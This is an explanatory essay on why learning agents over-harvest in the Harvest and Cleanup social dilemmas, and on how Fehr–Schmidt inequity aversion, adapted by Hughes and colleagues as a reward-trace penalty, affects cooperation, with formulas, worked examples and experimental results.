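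Where the cooperation curve is higher, the failure needs another explanation. Guo and colleagues found such a region in their open-map version of Harvest, where an agent earns more by cooperating if everyone else does. Independent learners in Harvest nevertheless tend to strip the map. They may be missing an outcome that each of them would have reason to keep, as the pairs in the middle range of Barfuss's example do, but they may also face greed that the diagram doesn't show. Returns in these studies normally count every reward in an episode equally, whereas the agents discount later rewards. For the last apple, that difference is enough to reverse the choice: a fifth of the harvest is worth 4 without discounting and 0.40 with it.

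Perolat and colleagues varied the agents instead of the rules. Their appendix includes Schelling diagrams for groups that mix discount factors of 0.99 and 0.9, fast and slow players, and large and small neural networks. These mixtures can show which agents gain from others' losses, but they are less useful for separating the two kinds of cause. An agent with a lower discount factor has less reason to spare an apple, and it also learns less about distant consequences because its estimates give them little weight. A faster player is more skilled, but it also faces a different choice because it can reach a contested apple before its rivals do.

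Two of the 2017 results are more informative. The lone DQN learner harvested sustainably, so the algorithm can handle the delay between eating and regrowth, at least on a small map. The agent that could keep rivals out of its territory spared apples there, as expected if incentives were the main obstacle. But keeping rivals out also shielded the agent from their changing behaviour, which made the learning problem easier.

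### Losses that arrive late

Temporal credit assignment is the problem of working out which earlier action caused a later reward or loss. In these games, an agent has to connect a choice that brought an immediate reward with harm that builds up much later. Hughes and colleagues name this problem as one of two obstacles to cooperation, alongside the problem of collective action, and note that learning such connections is error-prone for animals as well as algorithms.

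When an agent eats the last apple in a patch, it gets the reward in the same step, but it loses the apples that would have grown there later. If it had left the apple, there is about a two-in-three chance that no new one would have appeared in the next 20 steps. Over 100 steps, the patch would have produced two apples on average, but about one time in seven it would have produced none, and about as often four or more. The agent can't observe the missing apples, so it can only compare many occasions when it ate the last apple with many when it didn't, while it collects other apples elsewhere and other agents interfere with the patch.

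A3C's learning rule makes the asymmetry concrete. The algorithm judges an action by its estimated advantage,

A = r₀ + γr₁ + … + γᵏ⁻¹rₖ₋₁ + γᵏV(sₖ) − V(s₀),

where V(s) is the agent's own prediction of its future return from situation s. The rule adds up k real rewards and uses the prediction for everything after them. An apple eaten now enters as r₀. Most of the harm from stripping the patch falls after step k, so it counts only if the agent has already learned to predict lower returns when a patch is bare. If the agent has walked away in the meantime, the bare patch may no longer be in view.

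Experiments support the importance of timing. When Hughes and colleagues delayed the fairness signal in their agents' rewards, its benefit disappeared. This suggests that the agents needed feedback close to the action, but it doesn't measure how much restraint ordinary learners would show if they could trace the consequences perfectly. Two other results suggest that credit assignment can't be the only cause of depletion. The lone learner overcame the delay between its actions and their consequences, and the language models in *OpenSocialJax* stripped their orchards even though their instructions included the regrowth rule. In their notes, the Claude agents reasoned that others would take any apples they spared, which is an argument about incentives.

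### Learning among other learners

The algorithms assume a fixed environment, but each agent's environment changes as the other agents learn, a problem called non-stationarity. In DQN, for example, the agent adjusts its estimate of an action's value towards the reward it received plus the discounted value of the best next action. The estimate settles if the environment stays the same, but if the other agents keep changing, the value being estimated keeps changing too.

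The value of leaving the last apple can change in this way as the other agents learn. Early in training, they wander about and rarely take it, so leaving it may be worth close to 1.98 to an agent that can collect the new apples. Once they have learned to find apples quickly, leaving it may be worth 0.32 or less. If the others instead became more restrained, an agent that still expected them to take the apple would keep eating first, which would give them a reason to do the same.

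DQN, A3C and PPO are model-free, meaning that they learn from past rewards without building a model of how the world works. An agent that could plan, by contrast, would revise its choice as soon as it noticed a change in the other agents. *Model-free conventions in multi-agent reinforcement learning with heterogeneous preferences* (Köster, McKee and colleagues, 2020) compares model-free learning to habit, using David Hume's example of two people rowing a boat. If the wind changes, rowers who depend on habit have to find a new rhythm by trial and error, even if both want the same thing.

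Other learners clearly violate the algorithms' assumption, but it is less clear whether this pushes a group towards depletion, because a changing partner can upset any habit, including a greedy one. In the 2017 experiment, learning caused the collapse and further learning ended it, although the agents ended it by removing one another. Barfuss, Flack and their coauthors also report that the randomness of ordinary reinforcement learning can greatly help cooperation, compared with equations that average it out. Occasional noise may move agents out of mutual defection. A smoother learning problem would therefore not necessarily prevent the apples from running out.

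### Finding restraint together

An agent can learn only from behavior it has tried. It can learn the benefit of eating by stepping onto an apple once, but it has to hold off for many steps to learn the benefit of restraint. For example, a DQN agent standing next to the last apple late in training already prefers to eat and picks at random among eight actions on one step in ten, so it holds off on fewer than 9 steps in 100. A new apple takes 50 steps to appear on average, and the chance that random actions alone will keep the agent away for that long is practically zero.

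An agent that harvests greedily, by contrast, gets more reward as soon as it starts to improve, while apples are still plentiful. All twelve agents in the 2017 group had learned to be greedy by the time restraint became valuable to them.

Restraint by a single agent would not have helped much at that point, because the others would have eaten whatever it spared. Several agents have to hold back in the same places at the same time. If five agents each independently tried restraint in one episode out of ten, all five would try it together in one episode out of 100,000. Köster and colleagues describe this kind of problem as joint exploration, in which agents can reach some parts of a game only by acting together, so no agent can find out alone what is there. They compare the wait for a first reward to training a pigeon to bowl by giving it no reward until it happens to bowl, which would take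 a very long time.

Perolat and colleagues documented that greedy harvesting emerges first in Harvest, but it is only an inference that poor exploration then keeps the agents from recovering. Even if the agents found shared restraint by chance, greedy harvesting could undo it, as the patch with three standing apples suggests. Better exploration would therefore help most in versions of the game where cooperation is stable once the group reaches it.

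### Starting to clean and continuing to clean

In Cleanup, a group can fail at two stages. A *start-up problem* arises when early contributors get little or nothing back because too few others have joined them. A *free-rider problem* arises later, when enough agents contribute and each would do better by leaving the work to the rest. The distinction comes from Marwell and Oliver's research on the critical mass needed for collective action. *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster et al., 2021) applies it to a variant of Cleanup with several kinds of pollution, and links the start-up problem to fear and the free-rider problem to greed.

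Köster and colleagues had studied the two problems in a different game, Allelopathic Harvest. Its 24 agents eat berries of several colors, and a berry ripens faster when more berries share its color. Each agent earns a reward of 2 for a berry of its favorite color and 1 for any other. Agents can replant unripe berries in another color, but this takes time they could spend eating. The berries start out evenly mixed and ripen slowly. The first agents to replant gain little, because a color has to become common before it ripens quickly. Once one color has taken over, all agents can benefit from the faster ripening, including those that never replant. Both problems made it harder for the independent learners to establish a common color, but they still did so, and some agents even worked towards a color that was not their favorite.

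In the *SocialJax* version of Cleanup, which needs at least three cleaners, an agent that cleans alone gets no reward, and it would also get none by waiting in the orchard. Its rewards therefore give it no reason to clean more or less often. This start-up problem is a difficulty of learning, and isn't strictly fear, because defecting doesn't bring a higher reward. If an agent loses a point each time it uses the cleaning beam, as in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, a lone cleaner does worse than an idle agent, and the start-up problem becomes one of incentives as well. The free-rider problem is about incentives in either version, so the better an agent learns, the more reliably it will stay in the orchard while others clean.

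A start-up problem and a free-rider problem can both end with little waste being cleaned, so the course of training is a better guide to which one a group has. A group with a start-up problem never cleans much, while one with a free-rider problem cleans for a time and then stops. Hughes and colleagues argue that agents in their 2018 version of Cleanup learn to cooperate first, and that agents in Harvest learn to defect first. If so, ordinary learners in that version of Cleanup get past the start but fail because of free-riding. Several language-model teams in *OpenSocialJax* also cleaned less over time, which fits the free-rider pattern.

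### People with cooperative partners

Two recent experiments with human participants come closer to isolating the difficulty of learning, because the researchers controlled how the other players behaved. In *How experience affects sustainable behavior when sharing a common pool resource* (2026), 351 people played three resource games in a row with three computer partners. The partners played tit-for-tat, cooperating if the participant cooperated and defecting if the participant defected. Participants played for money in one experiment and for raffle tickets in the other, and could earn the most by learning to sustain the resource.

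Most participants improved, but by the third game only 9.12 per cent had found a sustainable strategy that beat quick, unsustainable harvesting. Selfish partners can't explain this, since the partners were ready to cooperate and restraint was in the participant's own interest. The researchers attribute the failure partly to the difficulty of learning how the resource and the other players respond. A DQN agent gets thousands of episodes rather than three games, so the result is weak evidence of where such an agent would end up, but it does show that learners can miss a sustainable strategy that would benefit them.

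The companion study, *Social dynamics interfere with learning how to manage resources* (2026), tested whether other players make a resource harder to understand. Some of its 320 participants first practiced by sharing a resource with three computer partners that harvested sustainably, harvested unsustainably or cooperated conditionally. Others practiced alone or not at all. Every participant then managed a resource alone, where only understanding how it regrows could help. People who had practiced alone did best. Those who had practiced with consistently sustainable or consistently unsustainable partners also did better than people with no practice, but those who had practiced with conditional cooperators did not. The conditional cooperators had changed their harvests in response to the participant's, which probably made it hard to tell the effects of regrowth from the effects of the other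 players.

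## How inequity aversion becomes a reward signal

Hughes and colleagues tried to improve the incentives to cooperate and make cooperation easier to learn with one change to the rewards. They gave agents an intrinsic reward, set by the designer rather than the game, that penalises an agent whenever its recent earnings differ from those of the others. The penalty formula comes from the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt's *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation* (1999), which used it to describe how people weigh their own payoff against other people's.

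### The economists' formula

If n people receive payoffs x₁ to xₙ, the utility of person i is

Uᵢ = xᵢ − αᵢ/(n−1) × Σⱼ max(xⱼ − xᵢ, 0) − βᵢ/(n−1) × Σⱼ max(xᵢ − xⱼ, 0),

where both sums run over everyone except i. The term with α is the aversion to being behind, which economists call disadvantageous inequity aversion and often compare to envy. The term with β is the aversion to being ahead, or advantageous inequity aversion, which they compare to guilt. Person i doesn't care about gaps between other people. Dividing by n − 1 stops the penalties from growing just because the group is larger.

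With two people, someone who is ahead and has a β of 0.5 is indifferent between keeping a dollar and giving it to the other person, because the transfer closes the gap by two dollars. With a β of 1, they would be willing to throw a dollar away just to be less far ahead. Fehr and Schmidt found that implausible and kept β below 1, but they put no upper limit on α. Someone who is behind will give up a dollar if this costs the other person at least (1 + α)/α dollars, which is 1.25 dollars when α is 4.

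### The behaviour it was built to explain

People look fair in some laboratory games and selfish in others, and Fehr and Schmidt wanted one model to explain both. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and if the responder rejects the split, neither gets anything. A responder who cares only about money should accept any positive offer. But in the experiments that Fehr and Schmidt collected, 71 per cent of offers were between 40 and 50 per cent of the sum, fewer than 4 per cent were below 20 per cent, and responders often rejected low ones. In the model, accepting a share s of the sum is worth s − α(1 − 2s) to a responder who gets the smaller share, and rejecting it is worth nothing. The responder therefore rejects any share below α/(1 + 2α), which is a third when α is 1.

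By contrast, when nine proposers compete for one responder, the responder ends up with the whole sum after five or six rounds. The model predicts this even if every proposer strongly dislikes inequality. No proposer can prevent an unequal result by offering less, because someone else will make the winning offer, so each prefers to win.

The public goods game is the closest of these experiments to Cleanup. Players can keep their money or pay it into a common fund, and each unit paid in returns the same fraction of a unit to every player, so a player always loses money by contributing. Across the experiments that Fehr and Schmidt list, 73 per cent of players contributed nothing in the final round. In an experiment by Fehr and Simon Gächter in which players could pay to punish one another, roughly 80 per cent contributed everything.

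According to the model, when players can't punish each other, a player contributes only if a + β is at least 1 and few of the others are free-riding. In a group of four with a at 0.4, one player who never contributes is enough to make everyone else stop contributing. If players can punish, one player can lead everyone to contribute, provided that player is willing to contribute when the others do and dislikes being behind enough to pay to punish a free-rider.

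Aversion to being behind can harm cooperation when people can't punish free-riders, because they stop contributing sooner as free-riders get ahead of them. It can help when punishment is possible, because it makes the threat against free-riders credible.

### How well the model describes people

Fehr and Schmidt assumed that α is at least as large as β, so that people mind being behind at least as much as being ahead. Nunnari and Pozzi (2022), in *Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates*, pooled 289 estimates from 40 articles and found averages of 0.47 for α and 0.33 for β. These averages fit the assumption, but α was larger in only 57 of the 140 cases where researchers had estimated both parameters, and about 40 per cent of all the estimates of α were zero or negative.

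The type of experiment explains part of the disagreement. Fehr and Charness (2024), in *Social Preferences*, report results from a slightly larger version of the same dataset. In games of strategy, α averaged 0.73 and β 0.21. In dictator experiments, where one person decides how to divide the money, α averaged 0.27 and β 0.39. Fehr and Charness suggest that players in strategic games are more likely to see each other as opponents. If so, Fehr and Schmidt's assumption fits strategic games better than dictator experiments.

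Other economists doubted that people dislike being behind. Gary Charness and Matthew Rabin offered students a choice between 400 for each player and 400 for themselves and 750 for the other player. Anyone with a positive α should choose the equal payoffs, but 69 per cent chose the unequal ones. In reply to a similar study of economics and business students, Fehr, Schmidt and a colleague showed that people outside economics put more weight on equality. Later work supports them. In the studies that Fehr and Charness review, 7 to 12 per cent of students were inequity averse, compared with 23 to 68 per cent of people in broader samples. *The Fundamental Properties, Stability and Predictive Power of Distributional Preferences* (Fehr, Epper and Senn, 2023) classed 45 to 53 per cent of people in Swiss population samples as inequity averse and another 30 to 42 per cent as altruistic, meaning that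 they would pay to help someone poorer but not to reduce a richer person's payoff.

A more heated dispute concerned the parameters. Binmore and Shaked (2010), in *Experimental economics*, used the research on inequity aversion as a case study to argue that their field needed stricter standards. They objected that Fehr and Schmidt had chosen a mix of α and β values to suit the ultimatum game, then changed the mix in later papers. Fehr and Schmidt (2009), in *On Inequity Aversion*, replied that they had called their original test crude and had never claimed that the data pointed to a single mix. They said they had later reduced four types of people to two mainly because the newer games were too laborious to solve with four. Eckel and Gintis (2009), in *Blaming the Messenger*, also defended them and called the critique "deeply flawed". In a rejoinder with the same title as their critique, Binmore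 and Shaked answered that neither reply had disputed their facts.

The critics have a point, because a good fit to the data is weaker evidence for a model with adjustable parameters. But their objection matters less for learning agents, because the designer sets α and β. The designer needs to know whether the penalties change what the agents learn, and the penalties could do that even if no human had such preferences.

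### Payments at different moments

Fehr and Schmidt's formula compares one final payoff per person. In a grid game, agents collect rewards at different steps, so comparing them step by step gives absurd results. Suppose agents A and B each eat one apple every ten steps, five steps apart. Whenever A eats, B is behind by 1 and loses α. B would lose the same amount if it never ate, so its penalty would be no larger when it got nothing than when it got an equal share.

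Hughes and colleagues solved this by comparing reward traces, which are running sums of recent rewards in which older rewards count for less. At step t, agent j's trace is

eⱼ(t) = γλ eⱼ(t−1) + rⱼ(t),

where rⱼ(t) is the reward that the game pays agent j at that step, γ is the discount factor and λ is a setting that the designer chooses. The agent then learns from the subjective reward

uᵢ(t) = rᵢ(t) − αᵢ/(N−1) × Σⱼ max(eⱼ(t) − eᵢ(t), 0) − βᵢ/(N−1) × Σⱼ max(eᵢ(t) − eⱼ(t), 0).

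This is Fehr and Schmidt's formula, except that the two penalties use traces and the current reward replaces the final payoff. The traces include apples and fines but not the penalties, so an agent's penalty for being ahead doesn't lower the trace that other agents compare with their own.

If γλ is 0.95, for example, an apple adds 1 to the trace when the agent eats it, 0.95 one step later and about 0.60 after ten steps. Its total contribution over time is 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20. If B never eats, it now loses 20α for each apple A eats. If the two agents take turns, B loses only about 2.6α per apple, because its own trace is nearly as high as A's.

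When λ is zero, the traces disappear and agents again compare only their rewards from the current step. As γλ approaches 1, rewards from early in the episode count nearly as much as recent ones.

### Five agents at one step

Suppose five agents have traces of 10, 4, 4, 1 and 1. The leader is ahead of the others by 6, 6, 9 and 9, a total of 30. With a β of 0.05, it loses 0.05/4 × 30 = 0.375 in reward at this step, and it will keep losing some reward at every step until the traces are equal.

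An agent with a trace of 1 trails three others by 9, 3 and 3 and is tied for last with the fourth. The gaps add up to 15, so with an α of 5 its penalty is 5/4 × 15 = 18.75. If it gives up 1 point to fine the leader 50 with the fining beam, the leader's trace falls to −40 and its own falls to 0. It now trails the other three agents by 4, 4 and 1, so its penalty falls to 5/4 × 9 = 11.25. After subtracting the point it gave up, it is 6.5 points better off at this step.

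Fining anyone else would not pay:

| Target of the fine | Total gap | Penalty | Penalty plus cost of fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 15 | 18.75 | 18.75 |
| The leader | 9 | 11.25 | 12.25 |
| An agent with a trace of 4 | 15 | 18.75 | 19.75 |
| The other agent with a trace of 1 | 18 | 22.50 | 23.50 |

(These figures ignore the fading of the traces between steps and assume that the agent doesn't mind being ahead. With a β of 0.05 as well, it would lose another 0.5 for being ahead of the fined leader.)

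An agent that fines another loses some of its own reward and falls further behind every agent it didn't fine, so fining is worthwhile only if the target is well ahead. The formula therefore gives an agent in last place a reason to punish the agent that has recently taken the most, without any rule about who deserves punishment.

### Restraint and punishment

Hughes and colleagues proposed two ways these penalties can lead to cooperation. An agent that is averse to being ahead cooperates directly, by restraining itself because over-harvesting has become less rewarding. An agent that is averse to being behind promotes cooperation indirectly, by fining those who take more, which makes over-harvesting less rewarding for them.

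The direct route looks weak at first, because eating an apple gives the leader in the example a reward of 1 and adds only 0.05 to the penalty at that step. In the short run, leaving the apple is also like throwing a dollar away, since nobody else gets anything. In Fehr and Schmidt's model, a person would do that only with a β of at least 1, which they considered implausible.

An argument in the appendix to the 2018 paper has the same difficulty. In a short-term Schelling diagram, x of the N agents cooperate, and a defector earns d while a cooperator earns a smaller payoff, c. Aversion to being ahead lowers the defector's payoff to d − β(d − c)x/N. (The appendix swaps α and β, so α appears in its version.) This penalty can never exceed β(d − c), so cooperation can be the better choice only if β is greater than 1. Hughes and colleagues require only that β be positive when they conclude that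 cooperation becomes better once enough others cooperate.

Traces can make the penalty as large as the reward, because each apple adds to the penalty repeatedly. If the agent stays ahead of all the others, eating one more apple adds a total penalty of β/(1 − γλ), before discounting. With a β of 0.05 and a γλ of 0.95, this equals 1, the value of the apple. At the same β, the penalty exceeds the reward if the trace's memory is longer and falls below it if the memory is shorter. The strength of the direct route therefore depends on λ as much as on β.

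Hughes and colleagues also argue that a modest penalty may be enough to deter a learner from defecting. An agent that has been cooperating has to discover how to defect through exploration, and its first attempts will be clumsy. If the extra reward for defecting is small, these attempts may earn less than cooperating, and the agent may never learn to defect well.

The indirect route needs very little aversion because using the beam takes little reward from the punisher. In Fehr and Schmidt's public goods game, a lone enforcer in a group of five will punish a free-rider if the enforcer loses less than α/(4(1 + α)) points for each point the free-rider loses. With the beam, the punisher loses 1/50, or 0.02, of a point for each point the target loses, so any α above about 0.09 would satisfy this condition. But Fehr and Schmidt's enforcer must also care enough about being ahead to contribute when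 others do. An agent in Harvest that minds only being behind lacks that reason to hold back, so it may punish the others without restraining its own harvesting.

An agent averse to being behind can also catch up by eating. With an α of 5 and a γλ of 0.95, an agent that stays behind everyone else gains 1 directly from eating an apple and up to 100 from the smaller penalties that follow. It therefore has a strong reason to take the last apple in a patch, just as the same aversion undermines people's contributions when they can't punish.

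Retaliation is another risk. If the fined leader in the example also has an α of 5, its trace of −40 costs it about 211 points at that step, and it may fine the enforcer in return. Hughes and colleagues expect this danger to discourage enforcers from fining one another, which would leave defectors as the main targets. They add that avoiding an enforcer in Harvest may itself be cooperative. Their theoretical argument relies on the assumption that defectors suffer more from the fines, so only experiments can show whether learning agents fine defectors more.

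### An early warning

Hughes and colleagues call inequity aversion an "early warning system". When an agent strips a patch in Harvest, its trace jumps as it collects the apples, long before the loss of the apples that would have grown there. If the agent is averse to being ahead, its penalty rises immediately. If the others are averse to being behind, their penalties do too, which gives them a reason to fine it while it is still over-harvesting.

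This timing matters because A3C counts the first few rewards after an action directly. A penalty that arrives within those steps affects learning even if the agent has not yet learned to predict the damage. Hughes and colleagues compare the effect to operant conditioning, in which prompt rewards and punishments shape an animal's behaviour. The direct route is easier to learn because the agent that takes the apples also receives the penalty. In the indirect route, one agent has to learn when to fire, and another has to connect the fine with what it was doing.

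But the penalties depend on inequality, not on the state of the resource. If all five agents strip the map at the same speed and each has a trace of 10, none is penalized. An agent that eats from a dense patch, where the apples will soon regrow, gets the same penalty as one that takes the same number and leaves the patch bare. The penalty comes at the right moment only when the agent doing the damage is also getting ahead. This is a limitation in Harvest, where groups can collapse with little inequality. The PPO agents that Mohamed and colleagues trained there ended up with almost equal scores, although such totals can hide larger gaps earlier on.

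### What the method requires

Inequity aversion requires every agent to know what all the others earn. Hughes and colleagues let each agent observe every player's reward trace at every step, including those of players it can't see. The designer also needs these rewards to calculate the penalties. The agents are therefore not strictly independent learners, even though each still trains its own policy. Later researchers have looked for ways to do without this information.

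The rewards must also be comparable, so that a point is worth the same to every agent. Fehr and Schmidt treated equal payoffs as the fair outcome because participants in a laboratory arrive as strangers and get their roles at random. That reasoning applies well to identical agents collecting identical apples, but less well to agents with different abilities or tasks. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that designers must choose the mix of preferences with particular care when a game's outcomes are asymmetric.

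Equal rewards may not be fair if one agent does more of the work. Fehr and Charness describe an experiment by Alexander Cappelen and colleagues in which people divided money they had earned from investments. About 44 per cent favoured an equal split regardless of what each person had put in, 38 per cent wanted shares to reflect how much each had invested, and 18 per cent thought people should keep what their own investment had produced. The traces in Cleanup fit only the first view. If an agent that cleans earns the same as one that never does, neither gets a penalty.

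The traces also can't be used to distinguish luck from greed, since they record only what each agent received. An agent that happens to find a full patch gets the same penalty as one that deliberately takes more than the others. Hughes and colleagues list this reliance on outcomes as a weakness in games with a lot of chance.

Finally, experimenters have to choose α, β, λ and how many agents have each preference. Hughes and colleagues tried a range of values and got their strongest results with an α of 5 and a β of 0.05. That α is higher than Fehr and Schmidt assumed for the most envious tenth of people, and the β is less than a sixth of the average human estimate. The two sets of values aren't directly comparable, because a trace counts each apple many times. Hughes and colleagues also chose theirs for how well they worked in two games, without measuring human fairness.

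## What the 2018 experiments found

Each kind of inequity aversion helped mainly in one game. In Cleanup, agents averse to being ahead kept the river clean and earned far more reward than plain A3C agents. In Harvest, a single agent averse to being behind could keep the other four from stripping the map, although the fines greatly reduced the group's reward.

Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018) trained groups of five A3C agents, as described in *Inequity aversion resolves intertemporal social dilemmas*, an early version of their paper. Each agent learned from 24 copies of the game running in parallel. Some groups had no penalties for inequality. In others, between one and all five agents were averse to being ahead or to being behind. The best results came from an α of 5 and a β of 0.05.

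For publication they changed "resolves" in the title to "improves cooperation in", which fits the results better. (They also changed the penalty formula. In the early version, each trace multiplies the agent's current reward, so nobody loses anything at a step when nobody earns anything. The published formula compares the traces themselves.)

### Two cleaners in Cleanup

Plain A3C agents did badly in Cleanup. When all five agents in a group were averse to being ahead, two of them consistently cleaned large amounts of waste, and the group achieved a high collective return without relying on punishment.

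Hughes and colleagues attribute the success to the clear signal an agent gets when it is ahead. It can shrink its penalty fastest by cleaning, because this makes more apples grow for the others. The formula supports this explanation. Suppose an agent is ahead of all four others, with β = 0.05 and γλ = 0.95, and ignore discounting. Eating an apple then has no net value to it, because the later penalties cancel the reward. When another agent eats an apple, that agent's trace gains 20 over time, which narrows one of the four gaps and reduces the leader's penalties by 0.05/4 × 20 = 0.25. As long as it stays ahead, the leader does better by growing apples for the others than by eating more itself.

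This explains why a leading agent would go to the river, but not why two agents keep working there. Once a cleaner has fallen behind, it no longer has a penalty to reduce, and an apple is worth a full point to it again. It may keep cleaning because, if it left, the orchard would soon stop producing apples for it too. It may also return to eat often enough to stay close to the leading agents.

The method needs many agents that are averse to being ahead, because each agent's aversion changes only its own rewards. A single such agent would clean for four others that have no reason to help. Hughes and colleagues see a parallel in people, whose aversion to being ahead varies between cultures.

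Aversion to being behind did not improve cooperation in Cleanup. Hughes and colleagues explain that a fine may push a free-rider to try something new, but doesn't make cleaning more attractive than the alternatives. Judging from the formula, another reason is that this aversion penalises the cleaners. With an α of 5 and the same traces, every apple eaten by an agent that is ahead of a cleaner adds 5/4 × 20 = 25 to the cleaner's later penalties. The cleaner is worse off for growing that apple, and would do better to compete for apples in the orchard.

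### One enforcer in Harvest

The results in Harvest were almost the reverse. When all five agents were averse to being ahead, the group did only slightly better than plain A3C agents in collective return, apples eaten and sustainability. Aversion to being behind improved all three measures much more, even when only one agent had it. That agent fined the others for over-harvesting, which made the apples last longer.

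According to Hughes and colleagues, aversion to being ahead is a noisy signal in Harvest because the penalty depends on exactly where the apples are, which changes quickly. The two games also differ in how soon an agent's sacrifice benefits the others. In Cleanup, once the river is clean enough, more cleaning soon gives the other agents more to eat, which raises their reward traces. In Harvest, leaving an apple uneaten helps the others only if it leads to regrowth later, so restraint does little to narrow the reward gap in the meantime.

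Fines can discourage over-harvesting when and where it happens. One enforcer can be enough because a fine lowers an agent's reward even if that agent has no social preference.

The result also differs from the recovery in the 2017 experiments, where the time-out beam may have saved the apples only by taking agents out of play. Fined agents stay in the game, so if the apples last longer, the agents must be behaving differently. Some of them, however, may have learned to avoid the enforcer rather than to leave sparse patches alone.

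Hughes and colleagues call this form of cooperation grossly inefficient because the group loses so much to fines. They compare it to laboratory games in which people pay to punish one another. Each hit takes 51 points from the group, which recovers the loss only if the fine leads to at least 51 more apples. Later agents have not always recovered their losses. In 2026, the inequity-averse agents that Mohamed and colleagues trained in Harvest finished with an average collective return of −1,935.

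### How large the gains were

The 2018 inequity-aversion paper presents its main results as learning curves. *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues, 2018), which Hughes and Leibo co-authored, gives final scores for comparison with its own method. It lists the inequity-averse agents' collective return as 275 in Cleanup and 750 in Harvest, compared with 89 and 485 for its own plain A3C agents.

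By these figures, inequity aversion tripled the return in Cleanup and raised it by about 55 per cent in Harvest. The comparison is rough because the A3C scores come from a separate set of runs with their own tuning. In a group of five, 275 points averages 55 each, or about one apple every 18 steps. If the Harvest score of 750 is net of fines, a group with ten hits per episode must have eaten 1,260 apples.

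Baselines also vary between studies. In *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior* (Wang, Hughes and colleagues, 2018), agents without a social reward ended near 0 in Cleanup and 400 in Harvest. These agents used a different learning algorithm, with some of its settings adjusted during training. According to the paper, a group in Harvest gets 400 if everyone collects apples as fast as possible. The inequity-averse agents therefore earned nearly twice as much as a group that depletes the apples. In Cleanup, the "three times as much" figure depends heavily on the baseline.

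In Harvest, one agent sometimes fails to learn and never collects an apple. This leaves only four agents harvesting and produces a very high collective return. Jaques and colleagues discarded training runs where this happened and wrote that Hughes and colleagues had done the same. Discarding them is sensible, since such a group succeeds only by losing a harvester. But the Harvest scores therefore describe selected runs, and anyone who repeats the experiment without this filter may get different averages.

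A reviewer for NeurIPS, the machine learning conference that published Hughes and colleagues' paper, wrote that the results seemed like "cherry-picking". The reviewer doubted that inequity aversion would help beyond the chosen games and settings, and pointed out that the number of possible strategies grows exponentially with the number of players. After the team replied, the reviewer agreed with a colleague that the method could apply to a wide range of problems and changed the score. The concern is still partly justified, because the researchers chose α and β for how well they worked in the same two games.

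### Postponing the penalty

Hughes and colleagues tested their idea of an early warning by delaying the penalties. In Cleanup, they delayed the penalty for being ahead and measured collective return. In Harvest, they delayed the penalty for being behind and measured the number of apples eaten, which leaves out the cost of the fines. The delay removed the benefit in both games.

This experiment is the most informative in the paper because it separates the size of a penalty from its timing. At a discount factor of 0.99, for example, a penalty that comes 20 steps late still carries about 82 per cent of its weight. An agent that could trace each penalty to its cause would therefore have nearly the same reason to cooperate as before. If such a delay ends cooperation, the change in incentives can't fully explain the original benefit.

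A delayed penalty may also discourage the wrong behavior. If an agent gets ahead in the orchard but the penalty arrives later, while it is cleaning the river, A3C may make the agent less likely to clean. In Harvest, an enforcer with a delayed penalty has the most reason to fire some time after the over-harvesting. By then, the target may be eating from a dense patch where the apples will soon regrow, so the fine discourages harmless behavior. The test shows that the penalty has to coincide with the behavior it is meant to change, but it doesn't rule out that a badly timed penalty is worse than none.

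### Giving, taking and dictating

Hughes and colleagues also checked whether their agents behave as people do in simple experiments on fairness. In dictator games, selfish players would give nothing, but most people give between 10 and 50 per cent of the money. The researchers built three small grid games modelled on such experiments, in which two agents collect apples in separate rooms and one has a button that affects the other.

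- In *Dictate apples*, all the apples start in the left room. The left agent can press the button at any time to send every apple it has not yet eaten to the right room.
- In *Give apples*, both rooms have apples, but the left room has twice as many. The left agent can add apples to the right room without losing any of its own.
- In *Take apples*, the left room again has twice as many. The right agent can destroy all the apples that the left agent has not yet eaten, but gains none itself.

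An agent that cares only about its own apples has no reason to press the button in any of these games, and the plain A3C agents behaved accordingly. Agents averse to being ahead pressed it significantly more often in *Dictate apples* and *Give apples*, even though doing so in *Dictate apples* could only reduce their own supply. Agents averse to being behind pressed it in *Take apples*.

The economists' formula and the version with traces lead to similar predictions about sharing. Fehr and Schmidt's threshold for sharing with one other player, a β of 0.5, applies here to the total penalty per apple, β/(1 − γλ). If the agent keeps an apple, it gains 1 minus this total. If it lets the other agent have the apple, it avoids the same amount in existing penalties. Sharing is therefore better when the total is above 0.5, which requires a β of only 0.025 when γλ is 0.95. (In practice β would have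 to be a little higher, because the game ends once the agents have eaten all the apples, and some of the penalties never arrive.)

These games show that A3C agents can learn to act on the preferences their designers give them, even when this leaves the agents with fewer apples. They are weaker evidence that the agents resemble people. The button in *Dictate apples* sends all the remaining apples at once, so an agent can control how much it gives only by timing the press. The comparison with people also concerns the direction of the behavior more than the amount. The part of the model tested in *Take apples* fits many people poorly, including most of the students in Charness and Rabin's experiment.

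### Why each preference suits one game

Hughes and colleagues use their simplified short-term argument to explain the pattern in Cleanup and Harvest. When x of N agents cooperate, aversion to being ahead costs a defector β(d − c)x/N, where d is a defector's payoff and c a cooperator's. Cooperating is the better choice once this loss exceeds the d − c that an agent gains by defecting, which happens when

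x > N/β.

This preference works best in a group that already has many cooperators, because defectors have a reason to join them only when there are more than N/β. In a group of five with a β of 2, that means at least three. With fewer, each agent earns more by defecting, and cooperation collapses.

Aversion to being behind works through punishment, and the condition runs the other way. Cooperation is the better choice only while

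x/N < 1 − 1/b,

where b measures how much harder the fines hit defectors than cooperators. This condition follows if fines cost a defector b(d − c)(N − x)/N more than they cost a cooperator. The idea is that a cooperator is behind every defector, so it has more reason to punish when there are more of them. With a b of 2 in a group of five, cooperation pays as long as no more than two agents cooperate. With a b of 10, it pays with up to four.

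However large b is, cooperating stops being advantageous before everyone does it, because agents lose their reason to punish as defectors disappear. The number of cooperators settles at this threshold. Below it, punishment leads more agents to cooperate, and above it, some can defect without much risk. Punishment can therefore get cooperation started, but on its own it leaves some defectors in the group.

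The two conditions fit the order in which Hughes and colleagues think the agents learn. In Cleanup, agents learn to cooperate first, so the group starts with many cooperators, and aversion to being ahead can keep them cooperating. In Harvest, agents learn to defect first, so few are cooperating when the apples start to run out, and punishment is the mechanism that works when there are few cooperators.

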